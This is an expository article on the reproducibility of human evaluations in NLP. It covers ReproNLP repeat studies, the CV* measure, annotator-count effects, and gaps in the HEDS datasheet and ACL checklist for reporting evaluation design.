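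Two group sizes, three levels of difficulty and three levels of training make 18 combinations, and the 20 experiments did not cover them all. The team settled for six experiments, which paired small and larger groups with easy, medium and hard tasks. Each pairing would have had only one experiment even if everything had gone well.

The attempt went badly because five of the six studies had flaws. Belz and colleagues describe the flaws without naming the studies, but the results of the first repeats illustrate the problems. They appeared in ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which labs repeat published evaluations and report the outcomes together, and which ran as ReproGen in 2021 and 2022. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports that one original study had a bug in the script that calculated its scores. It also reports that another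 had excluded workers who failed attention checks from later tasks, but had kept no record of what the checks were.

In Lin and colleagues' study of dialogue summaries, three annotators divided up 100 dialogues, except for ten that all three rated. For those ten, the researchers kept only the ratings of the "most experienced" annotator, without explaining what experience meant. The two labs that repeated the study tried keeping each annotator's ratings in turn, and the choice affected the ranking of the systems, even though it applied to only a tenth of the dialogues.

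The team could have corrected the flaws, but each repeat would then have differed from its original in a different way. A larger search would have required much more correspondence, and newly designed studies might not have resembled the ones researchers actually run. The team therefore decided to correct and standardize a somewhat larger set of experiments and have two labs run each new version, filling in any missing details the same way. They would mainly compare the two new runs with each other. Close agreement would show that the corrected design gives repeatable results, but the original result could still be wrong.

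### How to measure the distance between two runs

ReproNLP compares runs with several measures, which Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out. For a single system's score, the measure is a corrected coefficient of variation, CV*:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of runs, m is their average score and s* is their standard deviation, adjusted because small samples tend to underestimate it. With two runs, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average, so scores of 2 and 3 give a CV* of 40. The organizers call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. These bands are based on the results of earlier repeats, so they don't show how much precision a particular decision needs.

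CV* needs a scale that starts at zero, so ratings from 1 to 5 are first shifted to 0 to 4. This step can change the conclusion. Watson and Gkatzia (2024), in *ReproHum #0712-01*, repeated a study whose scores ran from −100 to 100 and calculated CV* values between 12 and 59 without shifting the scale. After adding 100 to every score, the average CV* for the same data is 6.6.

A comparison of systems depends more on their order. The measure P is the share of system pairs ranked in the same order in both runs. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so a P of about 50% is no better than chance. The organizers also report ordinary correlations between the two sets of scores.

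### Six groups of four annotators

One study has been repeated unusually often. In 2021, Feng and colleagues had four annotators rate the informativeness of seven summaries for each of ten meetings, in a fully crossed design with 280 judgements. For each meeting, one summary was written by a person, one came from a rival system called HMNet, and the other five came from a basic summarizer and four versions of it given extra labels marking keywords, redundant remarks or changes of topic. In *ReproHum #0043-4*, Lango, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with four new groups of four people. A lab in Bielefeld added another group of four, whose scores appear in Belz and Thomson's (2024) overview, *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

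| Summaries | Original | Prague 1 | Prague 2 | Prague 3 | Prague 4 | Bielefeld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.70 | 4.60 | 4.65 | 4.70 | 4.68 | 2.40 |
| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.68 | 2.23 | 2.90 | 3.08 | 2.20 |
| Basic + all labels | 3.33 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.52 |
| Basic + keywords | 3.20 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.93 | 2.35 | 2.18 |
| Basic + redundancy | 3.15 | 1.90 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.53 | 3.00 |
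| Basic + topics | 3.05 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.98 | 2.38 | 2.27 |
| Basic | 2.92 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.18 |

The basic summarizer scored 2.92 in the original evaluation and 1.53 in the first Prague run. On a scale that starts at zero, these scores become 1.92 and 0.53. They differ by 1.39 and average 1.225, so CV* is 113. The average CV* over all seven kinds of summary is about 71, which is very poor. Yet 18 of the 21 pairs of summary kinds came out in the same order in both evaluations, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99.

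The measures disagree because the Prague annotators gave the six automatic systems 1.2 points less on average. Every annotator rated every system, so a general difference in scores has little effect on the systems' order. Lango and colleagues suspect that the original annotators gave higher scores because, unlike the Prague annotators, they were PhD students who worked on language processing. They also mention that ChatGPT appeared between the two studies and may have raised people's expectations.

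Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether the extra labels helped. The version with all the labels beat the basic one in all six groups, by 0.27 points on average, although the difference was not statistically significant in any of the four Prague groups. The six groups together are better evidence than any one of them, but they are evidence only about these ten meetings.

It is much less clear which labels helped most. The version with all of them was the best of the four in the original and in one repeat, the redundancy version was best in three repeats, and the keyword version was best in one. In the original, the full version scored 0.18 points higher than the redundancy version. That gap has a standard deviation of 0.26 across the six groups, so a single group of four could not have established which of the two was better.

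The Bielefeld results agree with the original on only 12 of the 21 pairs, hardly better than chance. The four annotators' average of 2.40 on the human summaries means that at least three of them rated those summaries lower than the other groups did, so one careless annotator cannot be the reason. A likelier explanation is something that affected at least three people, such as how they understood the task.

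A single annotator can still have a noticeable effect. In the fourth Prague group, one person's ratings had little in common with those of the other three. Without that person, the basic summarizer's score falls from 1.88 to 1.53.

### A crowd of 180

Hosking and colleagues compared four systems that rephrase sentences. Annotators saw two versions of a sentence and chose the one closer in meaning to the original. The study had 1,800 comparisons, each judged three times. Watson and Gkatzia split the comparisons into 60 batches of 30 and gave each batch to three people, so their repeat needed 180 annotators. A lab in Chicago also used 180. The number of annotators in the original study is unknown.

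| System | Original | Chicago | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 36 | 37 | 23 |
| HRQ-VAE | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Latent BoW | −16 | −15 | −9 |
| Separator | −24 | −30 | −18 |

Scores range from −100, for a system that lost every comparison, to 100, for one that won them all. The systems ranked in the same order in all three runs, and the average CV* is 6.

Watson and Gkatzia, who ran the Edinburgh study, note that its scores cover a narrower range, which is probably due to how they calculated them. They describe dividing each system's wins minus losses by all 1,800 comparisons, though each system took part in only 900. Dividing by 900 would give scores of 46, 7, −17 and −36. These are slightly further apart than the scores in the other runs, as expected given that Watson and Gkatzia took a majority vote on each comparison.

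The correction would hardly change CV*. Between the original and the Edinburgh run, the average CV* is 6.6 with the published scores and 7.1 with the doubled ones. A measure that changes so little when every score doubles is a poor way to judge whether a repeat run produced similar preference scores. After the shift, such scores cluster around 100, so even large changes are small in percentage terms. If two systems scored 4 and −4 in one run and swapped scores in the next, CV* would be 8, which counts as good.

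### Results of the later rounds

In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, ReproHum's partner labs ran 22 repeats of 15 experiments. In half of the repeats, every pair of systems came out in the same order as in the original experiment. Across all the repeats, about three quarters of the pairs did.

Some of the failures were severe. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which two annotators marked errors in scientific definitions from three systems. Both annotators saw an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions, respectively. When two new annotators repeated the evaluation, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system with the fewest errors became the one with the most.

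The organizers had language models do the same task and got 25%, 35% and 85%. They concluded that the original result was more likely to be right, and stressed that the new annotators might have been an unusual sample. The models' results support the original order, but models can share biases, and a few more human annotators would have been a more direct check.

These labs mostly reused the original outputs, so a repeat tests whether new annotators reach the same result on the same items. It can succeed even if other items would have produced a different ranking. The 2025 overview describes that round as probably the last.

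### Annotator counts and reproducibility

In both later rounds, the organizers observed that experiments with more annotators tended to have lower CV* values. In the combined results from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that CV* was below 23 in 13 of the 14 cases with seven or more annotators.

The pattern is much weaker for the order of the systems. The table divides the 15 experiments from 2024 and 2025 at the boundary that ReproHum originally planned to use. Where the original count is unknown, the table uses the count from the repeats.

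| Annotators | Experiments | Median CV* | Average share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 7 | 34 | 71% |
| 6 or more | 8 | 6 | 80% |

The gap of 9 percentage points has a standard error of about 13, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap also depends on where the groups are divided, since moving one experiment with six annotators into the smaller group widens it to 18 points, with a standard error of about 12.

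A real effect of this size would not be surprising. Suppose that in the worked example from earlier sections, which has 300 judgements of each system, one system is 0.1 points better than another on the documents in the study. Two runs would put the systems in the same order 57% of the time with 3 annotators per run, and 76% of the time with 60. Fifteen experiments are too few to detect such a difference reliably, especially when they also differ in many other ways.

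Part of the difference in CV* comes from annotators' severity, which largely averages out in a group of 180 but not in a group of four. As in the meeting study, severity affects the scores much more than it affects the order. Many of the larger groups also chose between outputs, which produces low CV* values for the arithmetical reason given above.

The tasks differed too. Small groups checked scientific facts, counted repetitions or read long meeting transcripts, while the largest groups mostly compared short texts. The organizers note that results were less reproducible for harder tasks. Larger groups also tended to supply more judgements. The rephrasing study had 5,400 judgements and the meeting study 280, so their results would probably differ in stability even if the same number of people had done the work.

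A low CV* with few annotators also does not mean that a small group is enough. The study of dialogue summaries by Lin and colleagues had three annotators in every run and the lowest CV* of the 2023 round, at 2.8 for how well summaries avoided redundancy. But the systems' scores were close together. For the summaries of what the customer service agents had said, the correlation was only 0.49 between the original and one repeat, and 0.26 between the two repeats. For the fluency of the same summaries, the correlation between the original and one repeat was −0.73.

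Belz and Thomson also suggested in 2023 that experiments repeat better when every run has the same number of annotators. But of the studies whose results they could compare, only Lin and colleagues' was known to have used the same number in every run.

Evaluations with many annotators can also give different results when repeated. Puduppully and Lapata used 206 workers to compare five sets of basketball reports, and a first repeat with 262 workers gave nearly the same ranking. In a second repeat, the reports from a simple template ranked first for grammar, coherence and conciseness, although they had ranked last or tied for last on all three in the earlier runs. The lab could not explain this. Workers could do as many comparisons as they liked, and the overview gives no annotator count for the second repeat, so readers can't tell whether a few people made most of the comparisons.

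The closest thing to a direct test is a study of computer-generated speech with 34 listeners, which one lab repeated with 157 listeners and another with 37. At first neither repeat matched the original. Both came much closer after the organizers assumed that somebody had swapped the labels of two systems, with correlations with the original of 0.99 for the larger repeat and 0.83 for the smaller. Belz and Thomson suggest that the larger number of listeners may explain the better match. But the lab with 157 listeners had proposed the swap because it made its own results fit, and the original scores came from only 34 people, so an exact match with them is partly luck.

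A proper test would repeat one experiment several times with 4 annotators and several times with 60, keeping the items and the total number of judgements the same. The planned comparison of small and larger groups would not have done this, because each repeat was to use the original experiment's number of annotators.

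## Reporting forms and checklists, and whether they capture the design

Researchers running an evaluation need only a few minutes to record how many people took part and who judged what, but these details may be impossible to recover years later. Several groups have therefore designed forms to collect them before publication. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a long form about a single evaluation. The Responsible NLP Checklist is shorter, and authors complete it when they submit a paper to the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP).

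### From advice to forms

Before these forms existed, researchers mostly had published advice. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Only 55% specified the number of participants, and the median was four annotators. In 83% of the papers that gave enough information to tell, every annotator saw every example.

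They recommended at least three annotators for difficult expert tasks, and warned that larger studies of ordinary readers usually have too little statistical power with fewer than 50 participants. The figure of three comes from guidance on coding tasks, in which people sort texts into categories. Three people may be enough to settle a text's category without being enough to compare two systems.

HEDS first appeared in 2021. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) presented version 2.0 and described researchers' experience with the original. Many of the questions came from a 2020 survey of evaluations in text generation, which warned that two papers can use the same word, such as "fluency", for different qualities. That concern probably explains why much more of HEDS is about what annotators judged than about who judged which items.

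*HEDS 3.0* appeared first as a preprint (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and then in the proceedings of a 2025 workshop (Belz and Thomson, 2025).

The organizers of the NAACL 2022 conference developed the Responsible NLP Checklist with ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review service for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced the checklist as "intended to inform and educate", and it has since become part of the submission form.

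| | HEDS 3.0 | ACL checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Participants in reproduction exercises; other researchers if they wish | Authors of every submission to ACL Rolling Review |
| When | Ideally before collecting data | At submission |
| Who sees the answers | Anyone the researchers share them with | Reviewers, and readers of accepted papers since EMNLP 2025 |
| Who checks them | Nobody, though the software flags blank fields | Reviewers and editors |

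ReproGen asks its participants to complete HEDS. Researchers download their answers from the online form as a file, and the form doesn't send them to anyone. They can attach the file to a paper or a preregistration, a public record of the plan made before the study begins. The software can detect an empty field, but not a wrong number of annotators.

The ACL checklist is more strictly enforced. For each question, authors answer "yes" and point to a section of the paper, or answer "no" and explain why. According to ACL Rolling Review, a justified "no" is not a reason to reject a paper, but editors will reject a submission without review if its authors systematically fail to give sections or justifications. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) warns that incorrect or misleading answers can have the same result. Reviewers also consider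 the answers, although this doesn't mean that anyone checks each one against the paper.

### What the Human Evaluation Datasheet records

Version 3.0 has 41 questions about the experiment and another 21 about each quality that annotators judge. An evaluation of coherence, fluency and accuracy therefore takes 104 answers. These are the questions most relevant to the design:

| Question | What researchers enter | What remains unknown |
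|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1 | Number of outputs judged per system | How many people judged each output |
| 3.1.3 | Method, result and code of any power analysis | The size of the difference it assumed, unless the code shows it |
| 3.2.1 | Number of annotators who contributed to the results | How much each of them did |
| 3.3.3 | Quality checks and rules for exclusion | How many people or judgements the researchers removed |
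| 4.3.9 | How they turned raw responses into scores | Whether the scores they tested were independent |
| 4.3.10 | Methods for effect size and significance | What counted as one observation |
| 4.3.11 | Method and score for inter-annotator agreement | Which annotators and items the score covers |

Question 3.1.1 removes a common ambiguity by specifying outputs per system. A paper that mentions "100 summaries" might mean 100 from each of four systems or 25 from each.

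The power question is less useful because it concerns the sample of outputs. A researcher could calculate power for 100 outputs, ignore differences between annotators, and enter 80%. If the same three annotators judged every output, the true power could be far lower. Many researchers may not get as far as entering a figure, since Shimorina and Belz found that users of the first version had difficulty with the question.

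HEDS has no question on judgements per item or allocation. The preprint and the published version have the same question numbers, and Belz and Thomson generated the published appendix from the online form, so both versions and the form have this gap. A researcher might mention these details in a free-text answer, for example by writing that each score is the average of three ratings, but the form doesn't require it.

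Even so, the answers on a HEDS form would distinguish the earlier example's studies with 3 and 300 annotators. Both have 100 outputs per system, but the answers to question 3.2.1 are 3 and 300. The next table shows what a reader could work out from those two numbers alone, using the variances from the worked example. It assumes equal workloads and that every annotator judged both systems on the same documents.

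| Annotators | Possible judgements per summary | Standard error of a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.24 to 0.21 |
| 60 | 1 to 60 | 0.16 to 0.08 |
| 300 | 3 to 300 | 0.11 to 0.07 |

With only three annotators, the standard error is large however many judgements they make. With 60 annotators, the range is wide, but most papers that report "3 judgements per summary" would narrow that range to a single value of 0.12. HEDS therefore works better as an appendix to a paper than as a substitute for describing the design.

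A reader who has all three numbers also needs to know the allocation. Each of the following studies has 100 documents, 60 annotators and three judgements per summary, so the answers to questions 3.1.1 and 3.2.1 would be the same for every study.

| Allocation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Each annotator judges both systems on five documents | 0.12 |
| One annotator judges both systems on all 100 documents, and 59 share the remaining work | 0.15 |
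| 30 annotators judge only system X, and the other 30 judge only system Y | 0.22 |

The last figure assumes that annotators' severity has a variance of 0.5, slightly less than in the emoji study. Severity doesn't cancel in that design because no annotator judges both systems. Question 4.2.2 covers only whether annotators see one system's output or several during a single assessment, so the answer is the same whether an annotator judges X's summary now and Y's an hour later or never sees Y's.

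### What the ACL checklist records

The ACL checklist has five questions about people who annotate data or take part in research. They cover the instructions (D1), recruitment and pay (D2), consent (D3), ethics review (D4), and the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics (D5). None covers the number of annotators, judgements per item or allocation.

Two other questions come close to covering the design. B6 covers statistics such as the number of examples in the data, so authors might give the number of documents there. C3 covers error bars, but its guidance is written for computational experiments, with examples such as running a program with different random seeds. Authors could satisfy it with a confidence interval that treats 300 judgements as independent, even if three people made them all.

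Suppose a paper reports an evaluation of summaries of 100 documents, with three judgements per summary. The authors include the full instructions, state that they paid native English speakers £10 an hour through Prolific, explain how they obtained consent and ethics approval, and give the annotators' countries and age range. They can honestly answer "yes" to all five questions whether they hired 3 people or 300. Readers may still learn the number incidentally, for instance if the authors describe the annotators as two women and a man.

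The checklist's questions on annotators are mostly about treating people properly and being open about who they were. It wasn't meant to record experimental design, but authors and reviewers may take a complete set of answers as a sign that the paper describes its human evaluation adequately.

Newer forms don't necessarily fill the gap. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a card for reporting evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They note that repeating a human evaluation requires clear criteria, instructions and procedures. But the card's fields cover languages, benchmark scores, prompting methods, safety results and external risk assessments, so a developer could describe the annotators only in the footnotes.

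### Reporting before and after the checklist

In June 2026, Kunilovskaya and colleagues published the largest audit of whether reporting has improved, covering papers from the main ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "annotator", and found 1,995 papers. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 26 categories of information about each annotation task from the full texts. A task here means a group of annotators following the same instructions on the same data, so one paper can contain several. The final set had 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers.

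To test Gemini, 12 researchers annotated 72 tasks from 41 other papers and settled their disagreements through discussion. Gemini matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two researchers had agreed before discussion (79.2%). For the annotator count, it matched in 72% of tasks. In some of the mismatches, Gemini and the researchers will have given different numbers for the same study, which doesn't affect whether the count is recorded as reported.

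The test probably overstates how well the model performs, because the researchers started with 61 papers and dropped those whose tasks were hardest to separate. The full audit includes such papers.

The table sets the audit's figures beside the checklist questions that cover the same details.

| Detail | ACL checklist question | Reported, 2018–2021 | Reported, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | D1 | 20% | 40% |
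| Compensation | D2 | 38% | 63% |
| Source of annotators | D2 | 87% | 92% |
| Annotators' age | D5 | 1% | 7% |
| Number of items | B6 | 88% | 85% |
| Annotator count | None | 50% | 68% |
| Annotators per item | None | 69% | 63% |
| Items per annotator | None | 16% | 25% |

Papers came to report the total number of annotators more often, but the number of annotators per item less often. From 2022 to 2025, the share of tasks for which they reported both of these and the number of items could have been anywhere from 17% to 63%, depending on how much the omissions overlapped.

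A change in who annotates may explain part of both trends. The share of tasks using crowdsourcing fell from 47% to 25%, while the share using groups such as students, experts or hired assistants rose from 32% to 53%. The number of annotators is easier to report for a small in-house team than for a crowd, and researchers who crowdsource must choose how many workers will judge each item.

The low figures for items per annotator overstate how often this information is missing, because the model recorded only explicit statements. If three people judge all 100 items, there is little need to state that each judged 100. But when annotators judged different numbers of items, any average a reader can calculate hides those differences. The audit has no category for how items were allocated among annotators.

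#### No clear jump in 2022

Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. They fitted a trend that could change in level and slope in 2022, when the checklist took effect. Scores had been rising since 2018. They rose slightly more in 2022 and then levelled off, so the audit found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

This doesn't rule out an effect from the checklist. ACL largely based its checklist on one from the machine learning conference NeurIPS that dates from 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. The audit also has only eight yearly averages, four on each side of the change, and no comparable group of papers without a checklist. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of making the answers public, since that began only with EMNLP 2025.

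A combined score can also hide changes in particular details. Two of the largest gains were in the reporting of guidelines and compensation, which the checklist covers. This is consistent with authors reporting what a checklist includes, but reporting of the annotator count also rose by 19 points, and no checklist question is about that. The evidence for or against a checklist effect is therefore weak.

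#### Model evaluations report less

Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less about recruitment, pay, training and quality control than papers that used them to build a dataset. The gap persisted throughout the period. In a regression that controlled for publication year, dataset papers were substantially more likely to report at least one quality-control measure.

Some of that difference may be justified. The measures included a procedure for settling disagreements, which a dataset needs if each item is to have one label, but a study that compares average ratings does not. This can't explain the gap in recruitment and pay, which matter equally in both kinds of study. The comparisons also don't show whether evaluation papers leave out the annotator count more often.

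The reporting rates apply to papers that mention annotation prominently. As a check, Kunilovskaya and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. The significant differences between the two samples averaged about 5 percentage points, and the largest was 18. The researchers warn that their rates may overstate reporting in the field as a whole.

They recommend that papers describe each annotation task separately, including the number of annotators, the number of items and the number of annotators per item. They also recommend that papers on subjective topics report relevant facts about the annotators, such as age or political orientation, and that model evaluations give considerably more detail than they do now. A paper that followed these recommendations would report the three main numbers, but not how the items were allocated among the annotators.

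The audit's example of comprehensive reporting is the study by Haber and colleagues, in which 14 annotators labelled 15,000 comments in six batches, with 10 to 14 people on each batch. Even here, the passages that Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce don't give individual workloads, so one person could have labelled a few hundred comments or nearly all of them.

### The least a report must state

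A reader needs seven details to reconstruct a design. The table shows which of them the forms and recommendations cover.

| Detail | HEDS 3.0 | ACL checklist | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per system | Yes | Loosely, in B6 | Number of items |
| Annotator count | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judgements per item | No | No | Yes |
| Allocation | No | No | No |
| Spread of workload | No | No | No |
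| Exclusions | The rules, but not the numbers | No | Quality control in general |
| Unit of analysis | Partly | No | No |

Allocation includes whether the same person judged every system's output for a document. The unit of analysis is what the researcher counted as one observation in the statistical test, such as a judgement, a document average or a block average.

Researchers should report how many annotators they excluded, because HEDS records only the number who remain. In the recruitment study on Mechanical Turk, one analysis used 53 of the 276 annotators who had done the work. The smaller number is right for calculating the standard error, but readers also need the larger one to see how heavily the researchers filtered the data.

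All seven details fit into two sentences. This is a model report for an invented study with a block design:

> We randomly divided 100 articles into 20 blocks of five. Each block had its own three annotators, who rated both systems' summaries of every article in the block, so 60 annotators made ten ratings each. These 60 include replacements for four annotators who failed an attention check. We averaged each system's ratings within each block and ran a paired t-test on the 20 pairs of averages.

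A fully crossed study needs even fewer words, because "the same three people rated everything" covers the annotator count, judgements per item, allocation and workload. Irregular crowdsourcing needs slightly more. A researcher might write:

> One hundred workers rated both systems' summaries of 1,000 articles, with one worker per article. Workers chose how many articles to rate, from 1 to 45 (median 1), and the busiest 20 each rated 45.

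A reader can calculate from this that the effective number of annotators is about 25, which would not be possible from "100 workers" alone. The researcher would still have to report any exclusions and describe the test. For a mixed-effects model, the description should list the random effects, including any random slopes for annotators.

### Long forms and short ones

HEDS is still useful alongside these sentences, because another lab that wants to repeat a study also needs the interface, the exact question, the instructions and the rating scale. The ReproHum team had to ask authors for missing details over several rounds of correspondence, and a completed datasheet could have answered many of their questions. Shimorina and Belz also report that organizers could easily find differences between the original and the repeat because both were in the same format.

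The researchers who fill in HEDS gain little from the work. Users of the first version found most of it straightforward but still considered it a substantial burden. Shimorina and Belz acknowledged that researchers tend to avoid such work unless a conference requires it, and said they were preparing a shorter version that would halve the effort. Version 3.0 has more questions than its predecessor, though many of them come from splitting single questions into simpler parts. Belz and Thomson argue that the form becomes much quicker to complete with practice and that the benefits far outweigh the effort.

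That is plausible for a study that others are likely to repeat, or one whose main claim depends on human judgements. At a minute per answer, 104 answers take less than two hours, which is little compared with the work of collecting thousands of judgements. The form is harder to justify for a small check in which three colleagues compare 50 outputs. Researchers who complete it before the study begins can still change the number of annotators.

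For most papers, authors' time would be better spent answering one more question in the ACL checklist, which they already have to complete. It could cover how many people judged the outputs, how many judged each item, and how the researchers divided the work. Authors should have to give the numbers and a short description. If they can answer "yes, see section 4", they can point to a sentence that mentions only "three annotators".
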